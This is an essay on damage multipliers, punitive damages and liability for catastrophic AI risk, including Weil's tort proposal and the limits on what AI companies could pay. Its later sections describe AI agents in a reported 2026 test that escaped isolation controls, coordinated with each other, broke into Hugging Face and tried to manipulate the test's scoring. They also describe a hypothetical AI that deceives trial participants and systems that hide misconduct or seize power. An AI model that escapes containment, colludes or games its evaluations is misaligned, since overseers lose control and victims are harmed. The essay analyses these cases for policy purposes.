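A court could avoid this by setting a separate multiplier for each firm. In the third row, the careless firm would pay $24 million for a leak and the careful one $50 million, because the careful one was more likely to escape liability. Both would have the right incentives. But few people would accept a rule that charges the careful firm about twice as much for doing less damage. Craswell knows of few if any legal systems that set multipliers case by case. American antitrust law triples damages in every case, which would be right under the traditional formula if victims recovered from one violator in three.

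A serious weakness of a low uniform multiplier is that it can give a firm the right incentive to take a precaution but too little incentive to stay out of the business. With no multiplier, the careful firm in the third row expects to pay $5,000 a year in damages if each year carries the same risk, though its leaks do $50,000 of expected harm. If the plant earns $30,000 a year before damages, the firm will keep it open, and society will be $20,000 a year worse off. The higher case-by-case multiplier would lead the firm to close the plant. Craswell's objection is therefore much stronger when applied to how safely a firm should operate than to whether it should operate at all.

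### Lawsuits and guesses

In civil courts, larger awards attract more lawsuits, a difficulty that a regulator does not face. Hylton and Miceli (2002) show in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* that 1/p is therefore not generally the right multiplier there. Suppose each of a company's victims loses $10,000 and would have to spend $15,000 to sue. If courts award only compensation, nobody sues and the company pays nothing. If they multiply damages by four, every victim has a reason to sue, and if all of them win, the company pays four times the harm, because the multiplier has raised the p on which it was based. Each suit also takes up lawyers' time, which is a further reason to keep the multiplier down.

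Craswell gave another reason for a lower figure in an earlier article, *Damage Multipliers in Market Relationships*. When the victims are a firm's customers, higher damages raise the price they pay, so they are in effect buying a gamble on winning a lawsuit. Customers who dislike risk would rather have a lower price. This reasoning doesn't apply to bystanders, who buy nothing from the firm.

Estimating p is hard because harms that nobody traced to a company are missing from the records. Errors in the estimate matter more when p is small. If a court thinks that p is between 2 and 5 percent, the right multiplier could be anything from 20 to 50. If it thinks that p is between 80 and 90 percent, the range is only 1.11 to 1.25.

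### How jurors set punitive damages

In most American states, a jury would have to do this arithmetic. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) drew on an experiment with about 900 people in Texas eligible for jury service. The participants read short accounts of people injured by companies. Some rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, some rated how severely it deserved punishment, and others chose a sum in dollars. People from very different backgrounds largely agreed in their ratings, but the dollar awards were erratic. A dollar scale has no upper limit and no agreed reference point, so two equally angry people can easily write down $500,000 and $20 million.

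The same researchers tested the multiplier more directly in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (2000). They gave people cases that differed only in how likely the wrong was to be detected. A lower chance of detection should have led to larger awards, but it didn't. They then asked about a policy of raising penalties when detection was unlikely and lowering them when it was likely, and large majorities disapproved.

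Clearer instructions might help people who don't think of the multiplier on their own. But when the economist Viscusi gave mock jurors the formula in *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics* (2001), many still failed to apply it. People who reject the multiplier in principle are an even harder problem. Judges or legislators could set it instead, though they would have to defend it to the same public.

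In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998), Viscusi went further and proposed abolishing punitive damages against companies for safety and environmental harms. Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington did not generally allow them, so he compared those four states with the rest. From 1988 to 1992, the four states had 10.1 toxic chemical accidents per 100,000 people, while the other states had about 13.5. In both groups, 36 percent of facilities reduced their toxic discharges. He also found no sign of deterrence after adjusting for differences such as income and industry.

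Viscusi disclosed that Exxon, which was then fighting a punitive award, helped to fund this research. The comparison is also limited because four states are a small group, and a company with plants in many states may follow one safety policy in all of them. If juries set awards almost at random, as Viscusi suspects, the results are weak evidence of what a predictable multiplier would do.

Researchers disagree about whether real awards are that random. In *Variability in Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010) concluded that their data on actual verdicts did not support the worry about unpredictable juries. Real jurors hear evidence and argue with each other, and judges can reduce the jury's award.

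### Constitutional limits on the ratio

The U.S. Supreme Court has responded to very large awards by comparing punitive damages with compensation. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man discovered that BMW had repainted his new car without telling him. The jury put his loss at $4,000. His lawyer had multiplied that loss by the roughly 1,000 repainted cars BMW had sold as new across the country, and the jury added $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court cut to $2 million. The Supreme Court found the reduced award, at 500 times the compensation, grossly excessive. It called reprehensibility the most important sign of whether an award is reasonable, which is the opposite of what Polinsky and Shavell would advise. Justice Breyer's separate opinion considered the multiplier as a possible justification.

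In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The insurer had refused to settle claims against one of its customers. According to the Federalist Society, the majority wrote that few awards significantly "exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. It suggested that four to one might be close to the limit, but that a higher ratio could be acceptable when an especially bad act did little measurable damage. It also suggested, as the economists do, that a defendant's wealth could not justify an excessive award.

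The Supreme Court's reasoning conflicts with the multiplier on concealment. Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million punitive award partly on the ground that State Farm would be punished in at most one case out of 50,000. Taken at face value, that figure implies a total payment of $50 billion for $1 million of harm. The Supreme Court thought the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered, whereas the multiplier raises damages because punishment is rare.

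If the ratio of punitive damages to compensation is capped, the company pays too little once p falls below a certain level. Punitive damages should be (1 − p)/p times compensation, so a limit of nine to one allows full deterrence as long as p is at least 10 percent. At four to one, p has to be at least 20 percent. If p is 2 percent and the limit is nine to one, the company expects to pay only a fifth of the harm. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, criticizes the Court for drawing an arbitrary line, and on deterrence grounds he is right, because a fixed ratio weakens deterrence most where wrongdoing is easiest to hide.

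A limit still protects companies from juries that choose a number out of anger. Sharkey (2013) observes in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* that the Court has all but rejected economic deterrence in favor of retribution, but that state courts and legislatures may still adopt deterrence as their purpose.

### What the chance of liability means in a catastrophe

The U.S. Supreme Court set its strictest ratio of punitive damages to compensation in a case about a disaster that nobody could have hidden. In 1989 an Exxon supertanker ran onto a reef off Alaska after its captain had left the bridge, and millions of gallons of oil spilled into Prince William Sound. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the Court limited punitive damages to the amount of compensation, which reduced the award from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million. It based this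 limit on maritime law, not the Constitution. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, object that the Court turned the median ratio in past verdicts into a ceiling. The median is an odd choice for a maximum because about half of those verdicts had higher ratios.

If every victim of the Exxon Valdez spill had been paid, even a one-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would look too high for deterrence. Everyone knew whose ship it was, so p was close to one and the formula would give punitive damages of about zero. But *Economic Loss, Punitive Damages, and the Exxon Valdez Litigation* describes how a legal rule against recovering for certain economic losses left tens of thousands of people without compensation, while a smaller group shared the punitive damages. A company that is certain to be held liable for only half the harm pays the same on average as one that is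 held liable for all of it half the time. Letting more victims recover would correct the underpayment more directly than a multiplier, and the money would go to the people who lost it.

A catastrophe caused by an AI system would probably be at least as visible as an oil spill, but it might be much harder to tell whose system was responsible. For a catastrophe, p is therefore mostly the chance that victims can prove their case. They might have to show which company's model an attacker used, whether someone had altered it, and whether the company could reasonably have prevented the attack. Several companies might offer models capable of the same attack, and the company being sued might hold the logs needed to settle the matter.

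Even substantial doubt about proof produces only a modest multiplier. If the harm is $2 trillion and victims have an 80 percent chance of proving their case, the company should pay $2.5 trillion. If they have an even chance, it should pay $4 trillion. The formula matters more for smaller incidents that a company could conceal. If a security failure does $20 million of harm and has a one-in-ten chance of being discovered, the company should pay $200 million, which a company with $10 billion could afford. After a $2 trillion catastrophe, the same company would lose everything it owns whatever the multiplier.

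## What an AI company could pay after a catastrophe

Frontier AI companies are now much richer than the $10 billion company in the earlier examples. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of more than $1 trillion. To know whether it could pay for a catastrophe, we need to estimate both its assets and the harm in dollars.

### Pricing a million deaths

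Regulators price deaths with the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people each face a one-in-100,000 chance that a weak bridge will kill them, and each would pay $142 to have it repaired. The bridge would kill one of them on average, and together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent that death. This doesn't mean anyone would accept $14.2 million for certain death.

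The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. These values come from a table that accompanies its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for inflation and rising incomes. At that value, a million deaths are a harm of $14.2 trillion, nearly half of what the American economy produces in a year. Injuries and destroyed property would add to the harm. If the victims had only a 50% chance of proving whose system was responsible, dividing the $14.2 trillion by p would give a payment of $28.4 trillion.

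Multiplying the figure by a million takes it well beyond its intended use. Hardly anyone could pay $1.42 million to escape a one-in-ten risk of death, though most people would demand far more to accept one. The total also only adds up individual deaths, so it leaves out the harm from overwhelmed hospitals or a government that stops working.

Courts would probably award less per death than the value of a statistical life. American awards for a death usually depend heavily on the income and support that relatives have lost. But even if the average award were a tenth of that value, or $1.42 million, a million deaths would cost $1.42 trillion.

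### Cash, contracts and insurance

Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before going public, held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It then sold $26 billion of shares privately to business partners. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company expected about $79.4 billion from the public offering. Together these come to about $237 billion, before subtracting fees and whatever the company has spent since September.

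Anthropic raised money in order to spend it. It has promised $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due by September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but it made a small operating loss in the third quarter. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers and landlords would have claims on the same assets as the victims.

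Good figures for the other developers are older. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collected some in mid-2025, when OpenAI's latest valuation was $300 billion. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and, by one outside estimate, lost $5 billion. Trout's figures for Anthropic, a valuation of about $60 billion and annualized revenue of about $2 billion, are now far too low, and his OpenAI figures probably are too. Alphabet, Google's parent, had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions.

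Insurance would add little to any of these sums. Trout estimates that the largest commercial policies cover losses in the low billions of dollars, and that one company can get at most $20 billion in coverage by combining policies. All American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to cover hurricanes and car crashes.

| Source of money | Amount | Deaths it would cover at $14.2m each |
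|---|---|---|
| The most that commercial insurers would cover | $20bn | 1,400 |
| Anthropic's cash in September 2026 | $131.8bn | 9,300 |
| The same, plus the money from its November share sales | $237bn | 16,700 |
| All of Anthropic's shares at the offering price | $1.1tn | 77,000 |
| All the shares of a hypothetical diversified company | $3tn | 211,000 |

Anthropic could therefore pay for a disaster that killed several thousand people but could not come close to paying for one that killed a million.

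### Why a valuation is not a fund

The last two rows of the table overstate what could be collected, because nobody could collect the full market value of a company that had just caused a catastrophe. Investors in an AI company are mostly paying for profits they expect years from now, and they change their minds quickly. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reported that some unnamed investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its financial details. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That fall took about $190 billion off the value of the outstanding shares, more than all the cash Anthropic held in September.

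After a catastrophe, an AI company's customers would leave, and governments might order it to switch its models off. Most of the profits expected before the catastrophe would disappear just when they were needed to compensate victims. The company would have to pay those victims before its shareholders received anything.

If the damages exceeded what the company could pay, its shareholders would not have to cover the rest. Someone who bought a share for $83 can lose at most $83. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. They could lose those stakes, but as shareholders they would owe the victims nothing from their other assets.

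Selling new shares would not work either. If a company owed $14.2 trillion and an investor put in $10 billion, the money would go to the victims and the investor's shares would be worthless. A company that owed $20 billion and still had a good business could probably raise the money, because the new investors would own part of whatever it earned after paying the victims.

A company's valuation matters more for deterrence than for compensation. If its value falls by $1 trillion, shareholders lose that amount even if victims receive nothing, and managers who own shares lose with them. So it is reasonable to say that a company like Anthropic has about $1 trillion at stake, even though victims might collect only a quarter of that or less. Some of the loss would happen even without legal penalties, because customers would leave a company whose product had killed people.

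### The judgment-proof problem

A company that owes more than it can pay is judgment-proof. Shavell found in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company takes too little care and engages too much in dangerous activities, because it ignores the part of the harm that exceeds its wealth.

Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, so q is 0.1 percent. The expected harm is then $14.2 billion. If the company has $1 trillion to lose and is certain to be held liable, its expected loss is only

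qW = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

With an even chance of escaping liability, this falls to $500 million, and no multiplier can raise it.

The gap affects some decisions more than others. The table assumes that the company is certain to be held liable.

| Decision | Expected harm it prevents | What the company saves in expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| Not releasing the model | $14.2bn | $1bn |
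| Halving the chance of the catastrophe | $7.1bn | $0.5bn |
| Limiting the catastrophe to 100,000 deaths | $12.8bn | $0 |

The company will release the model if doing so would earn it $5 billion, even though society would be $9.2 billion worse off. It also won't spend $2 billion on testing that would halve the risk, even though the testing would prevent $7.1 billion of expected harm.

The third row is the most worrying. A system for shutting a model down quickly might not prevent an attack, but it could stop the attack before it killed most of the people it otherwise would. The company has only $1 trillion, which about 70,000 deaths would use up, so it would pay nothing more for any deaths beyond that. Even if the system limited the deaths to 100,000, the harm would be $1.42 trillion and the company would still lose everything. Liability therefore gives it no reason to build the system.

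Shavell found that a fault-based rule works somewhat better here than strict liability. Suppose testing costs $800 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, testing cuts the company's expected liability from $1 billion to $500 million, which saves less than the testing costs, so the company doesn't test. Under a fault-based rule that requires the testing, a company that tests owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. Testing then saves it the full $1 billion, so it is worth doing. But if the testing costs more than $1 billion, the company loses money by testing even under the fault-based rule.

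The same limit on wealth discourages a company from buying insurance. Full cover for this risk would cost at least $14.2 billion, if an insurer were willing to sell it, and would spare the company an expected loss of $1 billion.

### Coffee's deterrence trap

John Coffee, an American law professor, described a related difficulty for corporate fines in his 1981 article *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*. When detection is rare, the fine needed to deter an offence can exceed the company's wealth. He called this the deterrence trap. A company with W to lose will commit an offence if

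g > pW,

whatever fine the law allows. For example, if hiding a security failure is worth $30 billion to a company with $1 trillion, and the chance of detection is 2 percent, the fine would have to be $1.5 trillion. Taking everything the company has gives an expected fine of only $20 billion.

Coffee's trap can arise even when the harm is small, if the gain is large and detection is rare. Better detection would solve the problem. If the state caught 5 percent of such offences instead of 2 percent, a $600 billion fine would be enough. A million-death catastrophe is harder to deter because it combines Coffee's problem with Shavell's. The law deters a company only if its gain is less than pqW, and q can be tiny however good the investigators are. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.1 percent, the law deters only companies that would gain less than $500 million, which is less than three days of Anthropic's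 revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Coffee suggested that courts could collect fines in new shares instead of cash. This would help when a company is worth far more than the cash it holds, since a court could give a fifth of the company to a fund for victims without closing it. But shares in a company that has just caused a catastrophe might be worth very little, so his proposal fits ordinary corporate crime better.

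### Would a $20 billion bill be too much?

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked whether frontier AI companies would be judgment-proof if they owed about $20 billion. He thought this extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and very plausible for many of the startups. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, since they probably lacked the cash but might have been able to raise it. Anthropic now looks much more able to pay, because $20 billion was about 15 percent of the cash it held in September.

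Trout concluded that other pressures on these companies, such as the race for market share, distort their decisions at least as much as being judgment-proof does. He says this surprised him, and it goes somewhat against his earlier work. Part of his argument is a thought experiment about whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies always had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. His intuition is that they would not, and he thinks the same is true for $80 billion.

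His guess about Altman and Musk may well be right, but it doesn't count against Shavell. If the chance of an accident is one in a thousand, another $80 billion at stake adds only $80 million to a company's expected loss, so even a company that cared only about money would hardly change its behavior. A better test would be how its leaders would act if they had to count all $14.2 billion of the expected harm. Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most insurers could cover, and a million deaths would cost about 700 times as much.

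Trout also makes a better objection, that the simple model counts only a company's current assets and leaves out its future profits and everything its leaders care about besides money. The $1 trillion used above already includes the profits that investors expect. Other motives surely matter too, since few executives would be indifferent between 100,000 deaths and a million. But if we could rely on those motives, the law would hardly need to threaten AI companies with damages.

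The claim that no company could pay is weaker for diversified companies. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from advertising and cloud computing, and its AI division causes a disaster that kills 70,000 people. It would owe about $1 trillion. At 5 percent interest, the debt would cost $50 billion a year, which the company could pay from its other businesses while gradually repaying the principal. Anthropic, which sells only AI, would have to pay out of the business that had just failed. For disasters that kill tens of thousands of people, the threat of damages may therefore deter a company like Alphabet reasonably well but deter one that sells only AI poorly.

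If a million people died, the interest alone would be $710 billion a year, far more than any company earns. A disaster of that size would also damage the economy, which would reduce advertising revenue.

A parent company can protect its other businesses by putting the dangerous work in a subsidiary, since courts seldom make a parent pay a subsidiary's debts. The same rule protects rich shareholders. Trout thought xAI less likely to be judgment-proof partly because it was backed by Musk, who was then worth about $374 billion. But unless the law made shareholders liable for more than their stakes, Musk's fortune would help the victims only if he chose to pay.

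### Fines that AI companies face today

Legislators have so far set penalties that are tiny next to any of these sums.

| Law or bill | Status | Largest money penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | For general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
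| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US Congress) | In a House committee in late November 2026 | $2m a day, or $20m a day for defying an emergency order |

The three state laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They define catastrophic risk in almost the same way, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but large developers don't need to have their frameworks and outside audits until 2028.

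Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A $3 million fine may still be enough to make a company publish a document, because publishing costs little, but it is not enough to make the company delay a profitable model until its tests are finished. These fines could be a thousand times larger and still leave the company with plenty to lose.

European fines are much larger because they grow with the company. A fine of three percent of Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $2 billion if the company kept up its third-quarter pace for a year. A company pays such a fine for breaking the rules, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the expected fine doesn't fall as q falls. If a regulator had a 50 percent chance of catching a company that skipped a required test, the expected fine would be $1 billion, twice the $500 million expected loss from liability for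 the catastrophe in the earlier example.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. At a penalty of $20 million a day, a company would have to defy an order for about 137 years to lose $1 trillion. Anthropic's revenue was about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so a company of that size could pay the penalty and keep running the system if it thought the order was mistaken.

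The bill could also miss some important incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, but that break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

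### Excusing developers from mass harm

None of these laws and bills makes a company pay for the harm a catastrophe does. They leave that mostly to ordinary lawsuits, which one state bill would have restricted. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covered "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing on its own what would be a crime for a person. A developer would have owed nothing for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a transparency report and had published and followed a safety protocol.

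The bill listed the topics the protocol had to cover but set no standard for how safe the models had to be. If a developer had written a weak protocol, followed it, and harmed people through mere carelessness, the victims would have received nothing.

The threshold would also have created the opposite of marginal deterrence, because a careless developer could have owed less for a worse outcome. At the value of a statistical life, 99 deaths amount to about $1.4 billion in harm, and the developer could have been liable for all of it. With one more death, its liability would have dropped to zero.

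The bill would have removed liability across the whole range of disasters that are serious but still affordable, where the threat of damages works best. Anthropic's cash in September would have covered more than 9,000 deaths, and a diversified company could pay for many more. A defender of the bill could say that the threat of damages does little against a catastrophe, so the state might as well trade it for more transparency. That is a fair point about a disaster that kills a million people, but it doesn't justify a threshold of 100 deaths.

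OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The bill never reached a full Senate vote. The last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page is the bill's return to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026.

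Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a precedent for limiting liability for catastrophes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry owes for a radiological accident at the most insurance it can get. They think the prospect of a similar cap could persuade AI companies to adopt strict safety standards. The nuclear industry still pays up to its cap, so victims can count on receiving some money quickly, whereas SB 3444 would have left the victims of a careless developer with no such fund. Kierans and colleagues also note that the nuclear cap does not reduce the danger itself, and that victims or taxpayers bear any harm above it.

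## Charging for catastrophic risk before the catastrophe

A company owes damages for a catastrophe only after it has happened, when the loss is too large for any company to cover. A state can instead penalize the act that creates the danger, as it fines drivers for speeding whether or not they hit anyone. Because every company that takes the risk pays, each payment can be much smaller.

Suppose a company releases a model that has a chance q of causing harm H. A fine that the company pays only for the harm itself should be H/p, as before. If the company instead pays whenever the state catches it taking the risk, its expected payment is pf, which equals the expected harm, qH, when

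f = qH/p.

If releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths, and p is one, the fine on the harm is $14.2 trillion and the fine on the release is $14.2 billion. A company with $1 trillion could pay only the release fine, which is about 6 percent of the cash Anthropic had after its share sales. A company that expected to earn $5 billion from the model would no longer release it. Testing that halved the risk would cut the release fine by $7.1 billion, and a shutdown system that limited the deaths to 100,000 would cut it by $12.8 billion. The company would have a reason to pay for both, provided that the state could tell they worked.

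A fine on the release also has a limit. It cannot exceed W, so it can match the expected harm only if

q ≤ pW/H.

If a company has $1 trillion to lose and detection is certain, it can pay the charge for risking a million deaths only while the risk is below about 7 percent. For human extinction, eight billion lives at $14.2 million each come to about $114 quadrillion, so the company can't pay once the risk exceeds about one in 114,000. That American value per life is probably too high for the whole world, but using a tenth of it would only raise the limit to about one in 11,000. Neither estimate counts future generations.

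The main drawback of charging for the release is that the state has to know q, the probability that the release causes a catastrophe. A court that waits for the harm doesn't need to know q, because the company multiplies the fine by q when it decides whether to release. Regulators can estimate the danger of speeding from millions of car trips, but they have no similar record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate q.

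### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would let courts impose the charge after a smaller accident reveals the danger. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) combines this charge with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

Strict liability matters because negligence law covers a narrow set of decisions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil points out that a court will consider whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed to drive such a heavy car. Similarly, it would consider whether an AI company skipped a reasonable precaution, but probably not whether the company should have built the model at all. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm even if it took reasonable precautions, so it has to consider for itself whether to build the model. American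 courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however careful people are.

The insurance a developer must carry would grow with the dangerous capabilities of its models. A developer could not deploy a model if it could neither buy an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself. Weil proposes this requirement mainly because some executives do not believe in catastrophic risk, and an insurer would probably be more cautious. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) add that insurance likely will not work without liability. A company that owes nothing for the harm it does has little reason to insure against it.

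The biggest AI companies already cannot buy as much insurance as they want, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Insurers also have reason to worry only about losses they might have to pay. Even with $20 billion of cover, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would cost insurers $20 million on average, a tiny fraction of the $14.2 billion in expected harm.

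Punitive damages are supposed to cover the rest. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, cannot find enough volunteers, and tricks or pressures people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

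The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation and CT is the total compensable harm, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

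Suppose half of the injuries in the trial came from the system's deception and half from mistakes in calculating doses. Preventing the deception would greatly reduce the catastrophic risk (EP = 0.9), while fixing the calculations would reduce it only slightly (EP = 0.1). The average EP is 0.5, so each deceived participant receives $36 million and each of the others receives $4 million. The total is still $2 billion, but $1.8 billion of it is now for injuries caused by deception, the failure that resembles a catastrophe.

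In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund instead of giving it all to the plaintiffs. This would leave the company's incentives unchanged.

### When near misses are rare

The company in the clinical trial pays $2 billion because an accident happened, but when it deployed the system, it could not be sure that one would. If the chance of an accident was 10 percent, the company expected to pay only $200 million for a risk that cost other people $2 billion.

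A near miss therefore plays the same role as detection. In the formula f = qH/p, p becomes the chance that a near miss happens and its victims sue and win. If that chance is 10 percent, the award in the clinical trial should be $20 billion.

Weil's formula makes this correction if CT means the compensable harm expected at deployment. A 10 percent chance of $10 million in injuries is an expected $1 million, so if those injuries occur, the plaintiffs' shares add up to ten times N. But Weil also describes estimating CT as working out how much compensable harm the system actually did. If CT is that figure, the formula makes no correction and the company pays too little.

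Making the correction brings back the limit on wealth. The table shows the punitive award needed for different risks of a million deaths.

| Risk of a million deaths (q) | Expected harm | Award if a near miss is certain | Award at a 10% chance | Award at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $14.2m | $14.2m | $142m | $1.42bn |
| 1 in 100,000 | $142m | $142m | $1.42bn | $14.2bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.42bn | $1.42bn | $14.2bn | $142bn |
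| 1 in 1,000 | $14.2bn | $14.2bn | $142bn | $1.42tn |

A company with $1 trillion can pay every award except the last. For a one-in-a-thousand risk, it can pay only if the chance of a near miss is at least 1.4 percent. Weil also gives the example of a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. At the values used here, the expected harm is $114 billion, and the company can pay only if the chance of a near miss is at least 11 percent.

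Weil acknowledges that his plan works badly if companies expect few warning shots, but he thinks a company only needs to expect at least one before any catastrophe. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, worried about highly capable systems that either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some dangerous systems would try to seize power too early and fail, while others would have goals too narrow to bother hiding. He may be right, but the most capable systems are probably the least likely to fail visibly.

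Companies might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a company cuts its chance of a near miss from 10 percent to 5 percent but leaves its risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand. If the award stays at $142 billion, the company saves $7.1 billion in expected damages for a change with almost no public benefit. Craswell's objection to multipliers applies here too, because the company's conduct affects its chance of paying.

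Weil answers this by weighting damages by EP, so that most of them attach to accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. A court could also double the award to $284 billion if it learned that near misses had become half as likely. But the court cannot collect more than $1 trillion. Once the chance of a near miss is below 1.4 percent, every further reduction saves the company money, and a company that eliminated near misses would pay none of the $14.2 billion charge.

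### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, resembled Weil's hypothetical. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). The agents were trying to manipulate the test's scoring.

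Hugging Face did not sue, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' activity and $100 million of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The known costs were small for a company of OpenAI's size. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports estimates that the investigation used $4 million to $15 million of computing.

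If no victim sues, Weil's punitive damages are zero, however large the risk was. But Hugging Face decided whether to sue under current law, which probably would have let it recover little more than the cost of cleaning up. If a jury had put the risk of a million deaths at one in 10,000, the company could have recovered at least $1.42 billion under Weil's formula, and it is hard to imagine a company passing that up. A victim that depended on OpenAI for business might still settle quietly.

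Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued in September for an order forbidding OpenAI from accessing computers without authorization, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI said the suit had no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Such an order might prevent another breach, but it would not make OpenAI pay for the risk it had already taken.

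California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous technology without adequate safeguards. He called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. The complaint says that OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. If these figures are right, warning shots may be common enough for Weil's plan, though many of these incidents may have harmed nobody outside OpenAI. It also seems that a company can keep many incidents from possible plaintiffs.

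The breach would probably score high on Weil's EP. Isolating the test better and monitoring the agents more closely might have stopped it, and both measures would also help against a model trying to do something much worse. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that agents looking for a way to cheat on a test are very different from agents that would kill a million people.

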